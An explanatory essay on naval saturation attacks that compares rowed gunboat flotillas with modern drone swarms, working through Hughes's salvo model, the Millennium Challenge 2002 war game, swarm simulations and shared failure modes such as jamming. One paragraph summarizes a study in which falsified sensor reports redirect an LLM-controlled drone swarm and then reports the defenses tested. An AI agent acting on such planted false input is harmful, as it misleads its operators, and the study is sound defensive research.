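| ΔB | Number of defending ships that the salvo puts out of action |

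The numerator is the number of missiles that get through, and dividing it by b₁ gives the number of ships put out of action. The result can't be less than zero or more than B. Hughes counted ships out of action rather than ships sunk because he estimated that sinking a ship took two to four times as much ordnance.

The subtraction separates this from Lanchester's law, and Hughes had a historical reason for it. In the four carrier battles of 1942, one carrier's air group could put about one enemy carrier out of action, and 13 of the 23 carriers that fought were knocked out. He could reproduce those battles without a separate term for defence, but by 1944 American fighters and anti-aircraft guns were so effective that he needed one.

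Hughes was modeling two fleets, so he also wrote a matching equation for the attacker's losses. The first equation is enough for an attack by one-way drones on a single ship, where αA becomes the number of drones on course to hit.

Suppose 30 drones approach a ship together. The crew has 60 seconds to shoot at them, fires once every five seconds, and hits with 90 percent of its shots (all these numbers are invented). It fires 12 times and destroys about 11 drones, so about 19 get through.

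Now suppose the same 30 drones attack the same ship one at a time, far enough apart for the crew to fire once at each. On average, about three get through. If wider spacing allows a second shot at each drone that survives the first, the average falls to 0.3.

Drones saturate this ship's defenses when they arrive faster than one every five seconds, which is far above the average rate on even the busiest morning in the Red Sea.

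If four hits would put the ship out of action, 15 drones arriving together would be enough on average, because the crew would shoot down 11 and the other four would hit. Thirty drones would score 19 hits, nearly five times as many as needed. Hughes called this surplus "overkill", but he saw some value in it because it gives the attacker a margin for mistakes and bad luck.

### Doubling the numbers

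Doubling a gunboat flotilla of any size quadruples the hits it can score. There are twice as many boats, and each lasts twice as long on average because the ship has more boats to sink.

Surviving longer doesn't help a drone, because it can attack only once. Other drones help it only by using up the defender's shots, and the ship in the example has 12 shots however many drones come. Ten drones arriving together would score almost no hits. Twenty would score about nine, 40 about 29 and 80 about 69. The first doubling turns a failed attack into a devastating one, but by the third, hits rise only a little faster than the number of drones. If the drones come one at a time, doubling their number doubles the hits.

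The best way to strengthen the ship also differs:

| The ship | Gunboats needed | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the examples | 16 | 15 |
| Destroys attackers twice as fast | 22 | 26 |
| Can take twice as many hits | 22 | 19 |

Faster shooting and a tougher hull help a ship equally against gunboats, but with these values, faster shooting helps much more against drones. The result would be different for a ship that took 20 hits to disable. Hughes argued for tougher ships. A hull that can absorb hits still protects the ship when the crew is surprised or uses poor tactics, and it also helps against mines and torpedoes.

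His most general conclusion was that if one fleet has twice as many ships, each ship in the smaller fleet needs twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power for the fleets to be equal. Chase had required only two of these. Wills (2022) writes that the salvo equations have become a standard way of understanding missile combat, and that they are part of a debate over whether the American navy has too few ships that are too large.

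That conclusion favors small craft, but it only compares ships with ships. A $35,000 drone can't be treated as half a destroyer, and it has no defensive power. For drones, the equation supports only the narrower claim that once a ship's defenses are saturated, every additional accurate drone hits.

### What the models leave out

Averages hide a good deal. Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, replaced the fixed numbers in the salvo model with random ones. Doing the same with the invented ship, while assuming that each of its 12 shots succeeds or fails independently, gives these chances of at least four hits:

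| Drones arriving together | Chance of putting the ship out of action |
|---|---|
| 13 | 11% |
| 14 | 34% |
| 15 | 72% |
| 16 | 100% |

With three more drones, the attacker goes from probably failing to being certain to succeed. Hughes called such situations unstable and thought they arose when ships could inflict much more damage than they could withstand.

Whether the shots are independent matters more than it may seem. Suppose the crew still hits with 90 percent of its shots on average, but the misses all come from a fault that disables every weapon in one attack out of ten. The average number of drones destroyed is the same, but an attack by just four drones would disable the ship one time in ten. If the shots were independent, all 12 would have to miss, and the chance of that is one in a trillion. The *Iver Huitfeldt*, with its missiles blocked and half its shells exploding early, was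 closer to the case of a shared fault. The attacker has the same problem if all its drones depend on one radio link.

The examples also assume the drones know where the ship is. Hughes added a factor between zero and one for how well the attacker has found its target. If only half of the 30 drones are on course and the crew shoots only at those, about four hit the ship instead of 19. If the crew can't tell which ones are on course, it wastes half its shots and nearly ten drones hit.

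Other versions of the model cover cases where the attacker doesn't know a target's exact position and has to spread its fire over an area. Armstrong's *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* traces the first of these to a student thesis by Mahon about ships fighting truck-mounted missile launchers. The trucks had little staying power and no way to shoot down missiles, but they were hard to find. Small craft near a coast may have the same protection.

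A third assumption is that all the targets are alike and receive equal shares of the attack. If two ships can each stop about 11 drones, 20 drones split evenly between them would achieve almost nothing. If all 20 attacked one ship and the other could not help it, about nine would get through. A fleet's total defensive power is therefore useful only if its ships can protect one another.

Hughes also assumed that a ship's guns and missiles stop everything until they are saturated and nothing afterwards. Galvin thought this undervalued decoys and jamming, which can mislead many missiles at once and are much harder to saturate. He proposed multiplying the number of missiles that get through by the share that the decoys fail to fool. If decoys worked on half of the 19 drones, nine or ten would still hit. But a decoy that fools a missile's radar would probably not fool an operator steering a drone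 boat by camera.

In 1990 T. R. Beall, one of Hughes's students, tested simple models of this kind on historical battles. They reproduced the results well when he put in what had happened, including which ships fired, for how long and how often they hit. Hughes concluded that no model, however detailed, could predict a battle in advance, because nobody would know those details. The formulas are better for seeing which factors matter than for calculating how many drones would sink a particular ship.

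### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous case of a fleet overwhelmed by a mass attack happened in a war game. In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that involved 13,500 people and combined real troops with computer simulation. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue confronted Red, an unnamed country that most people took to be Iran or Iraq. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red's 90 people against Blue's 350.

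*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Blue opened with an ultimatum that included a demand to surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and decided to strike first. When the fleet came within range, he fired missiles from launchers on land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. Speedboats full of explosives attacked at the same time. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the fleet's radar and missile-defence system, and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Blue's commander, General B. B. Bell, admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper said it was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

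General Buck Kernan, who headed the command running the exercise, had real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a landing and only 36 hours to do it. He ordered the umpires to refloat the fleet, and they later told Red to put its air defences in the open and forbade it to fire at transport aircraft. Van Riper gave up his command after six days.

Senior officers denied rigging the game. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* presents the exercise as the most realistic assessment of the command's ideas so far, but concedes, in a passage Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted". The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) compares the affair with a Japanese war game before Midway, in which the umpires cancelled the sinking of several carriers that the Americans then sank in the real battle. In *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015),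 Anderson, who had been on the Red team, and Dilegge call Millennium Challenge a "poster child" for how not to run a war game.

Refloating the ships was reasonable, since otherwise thousands of people would have had nothing to do for two weeks, but it was unreasonable to script the rest and then announce that the exercise had confirmed the command's ideas. That argument is mostly about what happened after the fleet sank. The exercise's value as evidence about saturation depends mainly on whether the first attack was realistic.

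Van Riper's report to the command, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes how the exercise's ship losses were decided. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface ships judged the damage from the simulated hits. The umpires then ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships that Blue needed to continue. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) announced the report's release.

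The report also describes a fault in the linked computer models that helped Red by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired officer later removed every hit by such a missile, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. If anything, this correction favored Blue, because it assumed the fleet could have stopped all those missiles without having fewer shots left for the others.

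Other faults favoured Blue. It fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles during the exercise, but it could have had at most 50, and only if the first of a new type had arrived a year early, so the exercise was a poor test of magazine depth. Red was also forbidden to start an attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, though darkness would have suited small boats.

Sceptics doubt that the attack was possible. The exercise had placed the fleet close to Red's coast, among civilian ships and aircraft, which gave it less warning and made it slower to fire. Naval Gazing (2018), a hobbyist's website, reports a harsher claim by the naval analyst Stuart Slade, who says that Van Riper used forces he didn't have and that his small boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. Naval Gazing considers this plausible but slightly less likely than the other explanations. In Zenko's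 version, the boats carried explosives and the missiles came from elsewhere, so Slade's objection about weight may not apply to most of the attack.

Van Riper probably found a real weakness, because Bell conceded it and fixing the known fault saved only one ship. But this was a single run of a simulation with serious errors, and Red never got a second unrestricted attempt against a fleet that expected the attack. Cruise missiles also seem to have sunk most of the ships, so the game is weaker evidence for the effectiveness of cheap boats.

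### Swarm against swarm

Researchers can now simulate such fights thousands of times. In 2026, two groups that shared several members, both including people from Hughes's old school, published simulations in which one drone swarm attacks something valuable and another defends it. The attackers shoot at the defenders repeatedly, so they resemble gunboats more than one-way drones. The defenders are interceptor drones rather than a ship's own guns.

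The first, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026), simulated 50, 75 or 100 attackers flying straight for a target, swerving only to avoid the 30 to 400 defenders that flew out to meet them. Every drone shot at the nearest enemy, and its chance of destroying that enemy fell smoothly with distance. The researchers also varied each side's range and rate of fire, and averaged the results of five random starts for each combination.

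Swerving was a considerable advantage. In one run, 40 attackers flew around 40 identically armed defenders and destroyed every defender and the target.

The researchers boiled the results down to an "effective" number of attackers, which allows for the quality of their weapons:

effective attackers = f × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The factor f depends on range. For 50 attackers whose weapons have the same range and rate of fire as the defenders', f is about 0.83, so they count as 41 effective attackers. To win, the defence needs roughly twice that many, or 83 drones. Even 83 may be too few, because at least a fifth of the attackers still survive at that ratio on the curve that Clark and colleagues fitted to their results.

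The exponent of 0.6 is close to the 0.5 that Lanchester's square law would give. With either exponent, doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces the number of defenders needed by about a third, not by half. Numbers therefore still matter more than rate of fire when both sides keep firing, as they did in Chase's work more than a century ago.

Clark and colleagues also show how a planner might choose between two defending drones when 50 attackers are coming. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two thirds of their range. The other has the same rate of fire and range as the attackers. The paper's formula puts the number needed at about 99 of the first type or 83 of the second, so the longer-ranged drone is the better buy unless it costs about 20 percent more.

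The defence collapsed in the simulation when the defenders' weapons reached less than a certain distance. Each attacker then counted for 10 to 100 times as much as it did against longer-range weapons. Nothing in the simulation's rules called for a sudden change at that range, and the researchers had not expected one. They think it has to do with how widely the attackers swerve. If attackers pass a defender at a distance its weapon can barely reach, adding more defenders of the same kind hardly helps. The researchers never varied the swerving distance, so the exact threshold is specific to this simulation.

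The second study, *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026), simulated 50 attackers against one to 70 defenders. For each number of defenders, a computer searched for the flight paths most likely to save the target. The researchers ran these searches with three ways of handling losses. The first let destroyed drones keep influencing the others' movements. The second reduced each drone's influence as its chance of being alive fell, and the third removed that influence completely once the chance fell to 50 percent.

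| How the model handles losses | Defenders needed if attackers have 10% more range | Defenders needed if defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed drones keep their influence | 21 | 21 |
| Influence fades | 52 | 37 |
| Influence stops at 50% | 65 | 30 |

The first row is wrong because its attackers kept swerving away from defenders that were almost certainly dead, and the computed defence used the dead ones as a fence. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding". It hid the effect of range completely and, when the attackers had the longer range, made the defence look two or three times cheaper than it was. The other two methods agreed fairly well with 200 random runs in which destroyed drones disappeared.

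Those two methods still differ by 13 defenders in one column and seven in the other, but range matters in both. Giving the defenders a slightly longer range than the attackers, instead of a slightly shorter one, saved the defence 15 drones by one method and 35 by the other.

All these totals are below the 83 that the first study's formula gives for equal weapons. The difference may come from the optimized flight paths or from the easier goal, since the defenders only had to save the target, not destroy every attacker. Walton and colleagues warn against using their numbers to plan a real defence until someone has measured how actual drones move, react and shoot.

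## What software coordination adds and how it fails

The drones in these simulations always reacted on time and never faltered, but real attackers have been less reliable. The third premise of the case for small craft is that enough of them can reach the ship and strike together. For gunboats, that depended on officers, signals and oars. Software can now do some of this work, though it has done less in combat than readers might expect from the word "swarm".

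### How gunboats kept together

Large gunboat flotillas fought in divisions, each led by an officer in one of the boats. He could shout to the nearest crews and signal to the others with flags, or with lanterns at night. Once the firing began, smoke hid the flags, so each boat's commander had to judge much of the fight for himself.

Gunboats had trouble reaching a target together and staying together. By Captain Cassin's account, Captain Tarbell's two divisions took about five hours to reach the *Junon* and open fire. The crews had only oars to hold the boats in place, and one boat drifted away from the Delaware flotilla within an hour.

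Each commander also had some choice about how close to get. If all the boats closed in, the ship had to divide its fire among them, but a boat that went in alone would have drawn most of it. Hanging back was therefore safer for each crew but worse for the flotilla. Roosevelt, in *On the Ocean*, wrote that the Americans seldom handled their gunboats "with any approach to temerity", although he thought the boats were bad enough to excuse this caution.

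### Five possible gains

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, suggests a practical test for a swarm. The drones should be able to share information, reassign tasks and adapt to losses, even under jamming.

Software might help attackers in five ways. The table gives the best public evidence for each.

| Possible gain | In combat | In trials or simulation | Still only a claim |
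|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving together | Yes, through planning beforehand | Five drones in formation | Large groups that correct their timing in flight |
| Dividing targets | Small groups, on land | Large benefit in simulation, for defenders | Hundreds of drones sharing out targets |
| Replacing losses | Small groups, on land | Yes, in simulation | Hundreds of drones reorganizing an attack |
| One operator for many craft | Cargo flights and small strike groups | Five drones | One person running a large attack on a ship |
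| No fear | Yes, with any uncrewed weapon | — | — |

Drones can arrive together without exchanging any information. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that it had placed deep inside Russia. Militarnyi attributes the result to eighteen months of preparation, since the drones did not act as a group. Planners can predict where a parked bomber will be, but a ship moves. Drones that shared their positions could adjust for a headwind or a change of course, and the early ones could wait for the late ones. No good public evidence shows a large group doing this against a ship.

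InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, describes a trial on a Maryland farm in which five small drones flew in a V formation towards a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera, selected five patches of the tank and pressed one button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosive, flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank's side one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had moved. This was an advance on steering each drone by hand, but a person had divided up the target and nobody was shooting at the drones.

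Dividing targets among drones matters less against one frigate than against a convoy, because a lone frigate is the only target. If ten drones each picked at random among ten ships, on average three or four ships would escape attack, while others would be attacked by two or three drones.

Ukrainian forces do use software that assigns tasks among drones. According to Militarnyi, the operator of Styx, a system from the company Swarmer, sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide the scouting and striking among themselves. Fink and Westlake (2026), who are among the developers of Swarmer's software, write in *NATO Drones* that it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That total is a poor measure of swarming because it would presumably include missions in which the software helped a single drone navigate.

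Styx can also adjust when the enemy destroys some of the drones. This is less useful if every drone is already flying at the same ship. It matters more when the drones have different jobs and the enemy destroys the one with the best camera. The software then has to detect the loss, but under jamming, a silent drone may have crashed or may only have lost contact. If the software wrongly treats it as crashed, two drones may end up doing the same job, and if it wrongly treats it as working, the job may not get done. The simulated "ghost herding", in which attackers swerved away from defenders that were almost certainly dead, was a similar mistake.

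The clearest case of one person running several drones at the front involves cargo. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry, which is trying to spread the technology, credits it for the increase, but more drones or better weather could also have helped.

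Those final minutes would be a problem in an attack. If one operator needed two minutes for each drone, ten drones would arrive over twenty minutes, and a ship's crew could deal with them one at a time. To strike together, the drones would need either more operators or the ability to finish on their own, as those in Maryland did.

The last gain, the absence of fear, is beyond doubt. The boats that sank the *Ivanovets* kept coming while its crew fired at them. But this advantage comes from taking the people off the boat, so a remotely steered boat has it without coordination software. Removing the crew also has drawbacks, because a gunboat commander could turn back in time to save his boat and two dozen men for a later attack, and a person close to the target may notice that something is wrong.

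### What armies had fielded by late 2026

Ukraine had come closest to using real swarms, but its coordinated groups were small. Militarnyi gives examples of three, eight and 25 coordinated drones, and concludes that neither Ukraine nor Russia was swarming at scale. In November 2026, LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* ("From the wedding drone to the swarm") still described swarming as the next step.

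Ukraine's progress in autonomy was also partial. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found significant progress with individual functions, mostly in aircraft, but people were still critical to decisions to attack. At sea, people piloted even the most advanced drone boats. A 23-foot Magura V7 drone boat armed with anti-aircraft missiles shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters in May 2025, but people controlled it, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

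Writers use the word "autonomous" loosely, much as they do "swarm". *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion piece by Sass, describes a "fully autonomous operation" in which a Ukrainian brigade used ground robots and first-person-view drones to make Russian soldiers surrender. But a pilot steers a first-person-view drone through its camera, so the operation was not fully autonomous. It was remarkable because no Ukrainian soldier took part directly in the assault.

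Russia had far more drones but less coordination between them. It was building thousands of Shahed-type drones a month and launching hundreds at a time, mixed with decoys and flying at different heights along different routes. Militarnyi found no public evidence that these drones divided targets among themselves or reorganized an attack in flight. Some of the decoys may relay communications, which would be a step towards a swarm.

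Accounts of Russia's first fully autonomous weapon disagree:

- Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a drone that selects its own targets, in October 2025.
- Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published by April 2026, drew on more than a dozen interviews. It concluded that no weapon yet did everything, from navigating to choosing and striking a target, without a pilot.
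- A New York Times analysis dates the first recorded Russian use to 6 July 2026, when a drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them an 18-year-old student. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, describes the wreckage. The drone carried a small commercial computer from the American company Nvidia in place of an antenna, and its software was probably looking for propane tanks.

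The disagreement is partly about definitions. The Harpy has found and attacked radars on its own since the 1990s, and a drone that looks for one kind of tank is more like a Harpy than a soldier. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judged in September that both countries had semi-autonomous drones in combat, and that battles with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones were plausible within a few years.

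The Zaporizhzhia drone was not part of a swarm either, because it had no antenna and so could not have exchanged information with other drones by radio.

The Ukrainian and Russian armies each coordinate large numbers of weapons through a ground-based network, called Delta in Ukraine and Svod in Russia. A drone finds a target, the software places it on a shared map, and an officer chooses a weapon, which may belong to an artillery battery that has no drones. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London quoted by Dominican Republic Post, says outsiders can't find out how much people really decide. She adds that commanders under pressure often do what the software suggests.

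China has demonstrated drone swarms publicly but has not proved that they would be effective in combat. In March 2026 state television broadcast a demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system with launch, command and support vehicles. Liang (2026) reports in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* that the state company CETC claims China is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use. The company also warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. The same caution applies to the world record that a Chinese team set with 116 underwater drones, which Hively (2026) treats as a sign of China's ambitions in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*.

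China's army may be as much of an obstacle as its software. According to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), writers in the army's own newspaper think drone warfare moves too fast for the Chinese chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. China studies the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but it can learn only so much without fighting.

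The United States was also mostly still developing and testing swarms. Auterion, the company behind the Maryland trial, makes its own swarm software. In July 2026 the news site РБК-Україна reported in *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* that Swarmer would combine its software with an American platform to develop swarms for the Pentagon. The choice of a Ukrainian company suggests that combat experience counts for a lot in this field.

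Nobody seems to have used a large swarm against a warship, whatever newspapers called the attacks.

### The breeze and the powder

Adding attackers protects a force well against separate accidents, but less well against a failure that affects all of them at once. When the gun on gunboat No. 121 broke loose in Delaware Bay, the flotilla lost the use of one gun. In the fight with the *Junon*, fifteen boats were in the same water when a breeze came up, and Roosevelt wrote that they became almost useless as soon as they felt it. Fifteen more boats would not have solved the problem, because the breeze would have reached them too.

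The Delaware flotilla may have had a different shared failure, bad powder. Its commander, Lieutenant Angus, wrote that the British frigate's shot passed over his boats while his boats' shot could not reach the grounded sloop. He enclosed a protest in which the other gunboat officers declared their powder unfit for service.

The detail about range supports the officers who blamed the powder, because the gunboats' long 32-pounders should have carried at least as far as the frigate's 18-pounders. But these officers had just failed to hit a stationary ship, which gave them an obvious reason to blame the powder, and Roosevelt offered bad powder only as a possible explanation. If the officers were right, bringing more boats with powder from the same supply would have achieved nothing.

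Launching more drones protects an attack against individual breakdowns, but not against a fault that disables all of them. In the invented example of a ship with 12 shots, 16 drones arriving together were certain to put it out of action. Suppose the attacker launches 20, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking down on the way. Fewer than 16 arrive about 4 percent of the time. With 30 drones, that risk falls below one in a million. If instead a single fault has a one-in-ten chance of disabling all the drones, the attack fails 10 percent of the time whether the attacker launches 20 drones or 300.

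### Modern shared failures

Jamming is the closest modern equivalent of the breeze, because it can affect every drone in an area that uses the same kind of link, but the defender can produce it on purpose. Ukraine and Russia are racing to automate weapons, and the news agency AP reports that many newer systems are shifting towards autonomous operation so that they can keep tracking a target under electronic attack.

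Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing an optical cable, which carries the pilot's signals in place of radio. Sass puts their reach at up to 30 kilometres from the front. Such a drone might threaten a ship close to shore, but not one a hundred kilometres out.

A link can also fail without enemy action. Ukrainian drone boats have relied heavily on Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, in his corrected account, writes that the network did not cover the sea around Crimea in September 2022, and that drone boats heading to attack the Russian fleet lost contact and washed ashore. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian drone commander reported that it was down along the entire front.

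False navigation signals leave a drone flying normally but give it the wrong position. The Ukrainian cargo drones avoid this problem by not using satellite navigation, and the ministry says this makes them invulnerable to electronic warfare. That claim is too strong, because the ministry also says that secure communications keep the drones oriented under jamming. The system may be much harder to disrupt, but it seems to depend on those communications instead of satellite navigation.

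Machines that run the same software can all fail at the same time. In February 2007, a group of American F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on the way from Hawaii to Japan, and a software error shut down navigation and other systems on all of them at once. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

Software that works correctly can still act on false information. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, simulated three civilian drones collecting data from 20 sensors on the ground. A language model read reports on each sensor and decided which sensors to visit. An attacker could redirect the drones by falsifying the reports, without tampering with the drones or the model.

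Checking the reports cut the share of time steps in which the drones followed the attacker's exact plan from 6.6 percent to 0.1 percent. But whenever the system rejected a report, it used the last one it had accepted, and the drones lost 74 to 79 percent more data than they did with no defence. A simpler check, which corrected schedules that neglected some sensors without detecting attacks, reduced the damage by 37.5 percent. The sensors were stationary, and out-of-date information about a moving ship would probably do more harm.

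Drones with identical recognition software could also all choose the wrong target. The Danish crews who twice mistook the *Africa*'s fallen flag for a surrender were all watching the same flag, and the drones could repeat such an error much more consistently. Among 20 human pilots, one or two might notice that the ship on the screen is a tanker, but 20 copies of one program, viewing it from similar angles, will tend to make the same identification, right or wrong.

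Fink and Westlake also warn that autonomy can't make up for unreliable information and "can accelerate the consequences". Their warning is more persuasive than a critic's would be because they develop this software.

### Less radio, more shared code

The table compares the ways of controlling a group of drones.

| Control | What could stop or mislead all of them at once |
|---|---|
| Preset route | False navigation signals, or a ship that moves |
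| Radio or satellite link to a pilot | Jamming or a network failure |
| Optical cable to a pilot | Little, but the cable limits the range |
| Onboard software, no link | The same fault or the same misidentification in every drone |
| Swarm software | A fault in the shared code, jamming between the drones, or false information that spreads through the group |

Onboard autonomy removes the need for a radio in the last part of an attack, but it adds a dependence on shared code. It also conflicts with coordination, because a drone that avoids losing its link by doing without a radio can't tell the other drones anything. Under heavy jamming, a swarm may turn back into a salvo of separate drones, which is still dangerous but lacks most of the advantages in the first table.

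The exchange may still favor the attacker. A defender can switch on a jammer when it is most useful, while an ordinary software fault occurs by chance. Engineers can also correct a fault in every drone before the next raid, whereas nobody could control the wind. Misidentification is more worrying, because a defender who learns what fools the software can repeat the trick until engineers change the code.

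Mixing designs reduces the risk of shared failure. The F-22 pilots got home because the aircraft beside them did not have the same fault. In the invented example, suppose the attacker sends 40 drones, split evenly between two designs, and each design has an independent 10 percent chance of a shared fault. Either half is enough to disable the ship, so the attack fails only if both designs fail. The chance of that is 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single design.

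With 30 drones the benefit is smaller. A fault in one design leaves 15, which in the example fail 28 percent of the time, and the total risk comes to about 6 percent. A mixed force works best when each half could do the job alone, which means buying more drones. Mixing designs also gives up some of the savings from building one cheap model in large numbers.

Two designs that look different may use the same commercial computer, maps or training images. Fink and Westlake want NATO countries to agree on common standards for the information that autonomous systems use. That would help drones from different suppliers work together, but a mistake in a standard could affect all of them.

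Another response is to let each drone decide more for itself, exchanging information only with its neighbours and following a simple rule if the messages stop. Homaei and colleagues include a similar fallback, a basic scheduler that ignores suspect reports and takes over when the system has rejected too many. Gunboats worked this way by necessity, since each had a commander who could watch the ship, the weather and the other boats and change his plan. But drones acting on local information will divide targets less well and time their arrival less closely, so the attacker loses some of the gain that justified the software.

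### Software for the defenders

Defenders can use the same methods, and dividing targets helps them more than it helps attackers all aiming at one ship. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, measured the benefit in a simulation at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the US government.

In each simulated fight, 8 to 12 attacking drones flew towards 4 to 8 fixed targets, and 10 to 16 interceptor drones tried to stop them. The interceptors always matched or outnumbered the attackers. Each interceptor could destroy one attacker and was lost in doing so. The defence succeeded only if it stopped every attacker before any target was hit.

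Allen compared three ways of deciding which attacker each interceptor should chase. In the first, each interceptor chased the nearest attacker. In the second, a central computer assigned the interceptors, taking distance into account but trying to send at least one after every attacker. In the third, the computer used game theory, treating the attackers as an intelligent opponent. It looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The interceptors followed their plan briefly, then the computer calculated a new one from the latest positions.

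| Defenders' tactics | Share of swerving attackers stopped | Complete success against swerving attackers | Complete success against attackers that fly straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest attacker | 80.2% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| Cover every attacker | 99.0% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Game theory | 99.1% | 96.8% | 96.6% |

The nearest-attacker rule stopped four out of five attackers but nearly always failed to stop them all. If ten attackers each had an independent 80 percent chance of being stopped, the defence would stop all ten only about 11 percent of the time.

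Game theory raised the success rate against swerving attackers from 94.6 to 96.8 percent, which cut failures by about 41 percent. Allen ran 500 fights with each of the two better tactics, so the difference was about eleven fights. That could easily be luck if the fights were unrelated, but both tactics faced the same 500 random situations. Comparing them fight by fight, Allen put the probability that game theory was really better at 99.9 percent against swerving attackers and 85.8 percent against attackers that flew straight.

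The much larger gain came from covering every attacker, which raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. A defender with no coordination software should probably make sure it can cover every attacker before working on equilibria.

These success rates are probably too high for a real fight. The attackers could not see the interceptors and swerved on a random schedule fixed at the start. Game theory therefore helped against attackers that did not react, and Allen has not yet tested it against ones that do. The interceptors were also always faster than the attackers. The simulation ignored height and, because it advanced in one-second steps, sometimes counted a miss of up to about 100 metres as an interception.

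The simulation also gave the defenders a coordinator that detected every drone and never lost contact with an interceptor. But an attacker can jam links too. If the coordinator failed, the interceptors might have to chase whichever drone was nearest, which worked in only about one in seven simulated fights.

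## Avoiding the swarm: distance, escorts and attacks on bases

Premise 5 of the case for small craft is that the defender has no countermeasure cheap enough to restore the balance. The oldest countermeasures needed only the ships and men a navy already had. Captains stayed away from waters where gunboats could catch them, sailed with other ships, and sent their own boats inshore to take or burn the enemy's small craft.

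### Keeping out of reach

Open water and a breeze protected a sailing ship fairly well. Gunboat crews could probably row at about three knots (nautical miles an hour) for hours, so a ship twenty miles offshore was nearly seven hours away, and the wind might rise during the trip out or back. A frigate sailing at eight knots could outrun them. Careful captains kept moving and avoided shoals and narrow channels, especially if the wind looked likely to drop.

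But much of the navy's work was close to the coast. Early in the war the Danes put out the lighthouse on Anholt, an island in the Kattegat, so the British had to show lights for their convoys from ships, which had to stay near the reefs they marked. The bomb vessel *Proselyte* ran onto Anholt's reef in the ice while doing this in December 1808. In May 1809, the British landed men from a ship of the line and a frigate and captured the island, mainly to relight the lighthouse. The gun-brig *Minx* had a similar job off the Skaw, where gunboats captured it in September 1809.

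Staying offshore does much less to keep drones away. Published estimates give the Magura V5 drone boat a range of about 800 kilometres, enough to reach most of the Black Sea from the Ukrainian coast. The estimate for the Shahed-136 is about 2,000 kilometres. Retreating into harbour protected most of Russia's larger ships for two years, until drones hit the *Admiral Essen* at Novorossiysk and the *Merkury* at Benghazi.

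A ship that turns and runs can still gain time. The table shows how long different attackers need to cover the last five nautical miles. The sailing frigate runs at 8 knots and the modern warship at 30. The attackers' speeds are approximate.

| Attacker | Ship at rest | Ship running directly away |
|---|---|---|
| Rowed gunboat, 3 knots | 100 minutes | Never catches it |
| Magura V5 drone boat, 42 knots | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |
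| Shahed-type drone, 100 knots | 3 minutes | A little over 4 minutes |
| Cruise missile, 480 knots | 38 seconds | 40 seconds |

Running from drone boats helps a warship a lot. A crew that could destroy one boat every two minutes would stop three if the ship were at rest and twelve if it were running. Running hardly helps against anything that flies, and it may not help much against Iran's fastest crewed boats either. According to *Iran's Mosquito Fleet* (2026), a repost of a New York Times article, those boats often exceed 115 miles an hour (about 100 knots), though presumably only in calm water.

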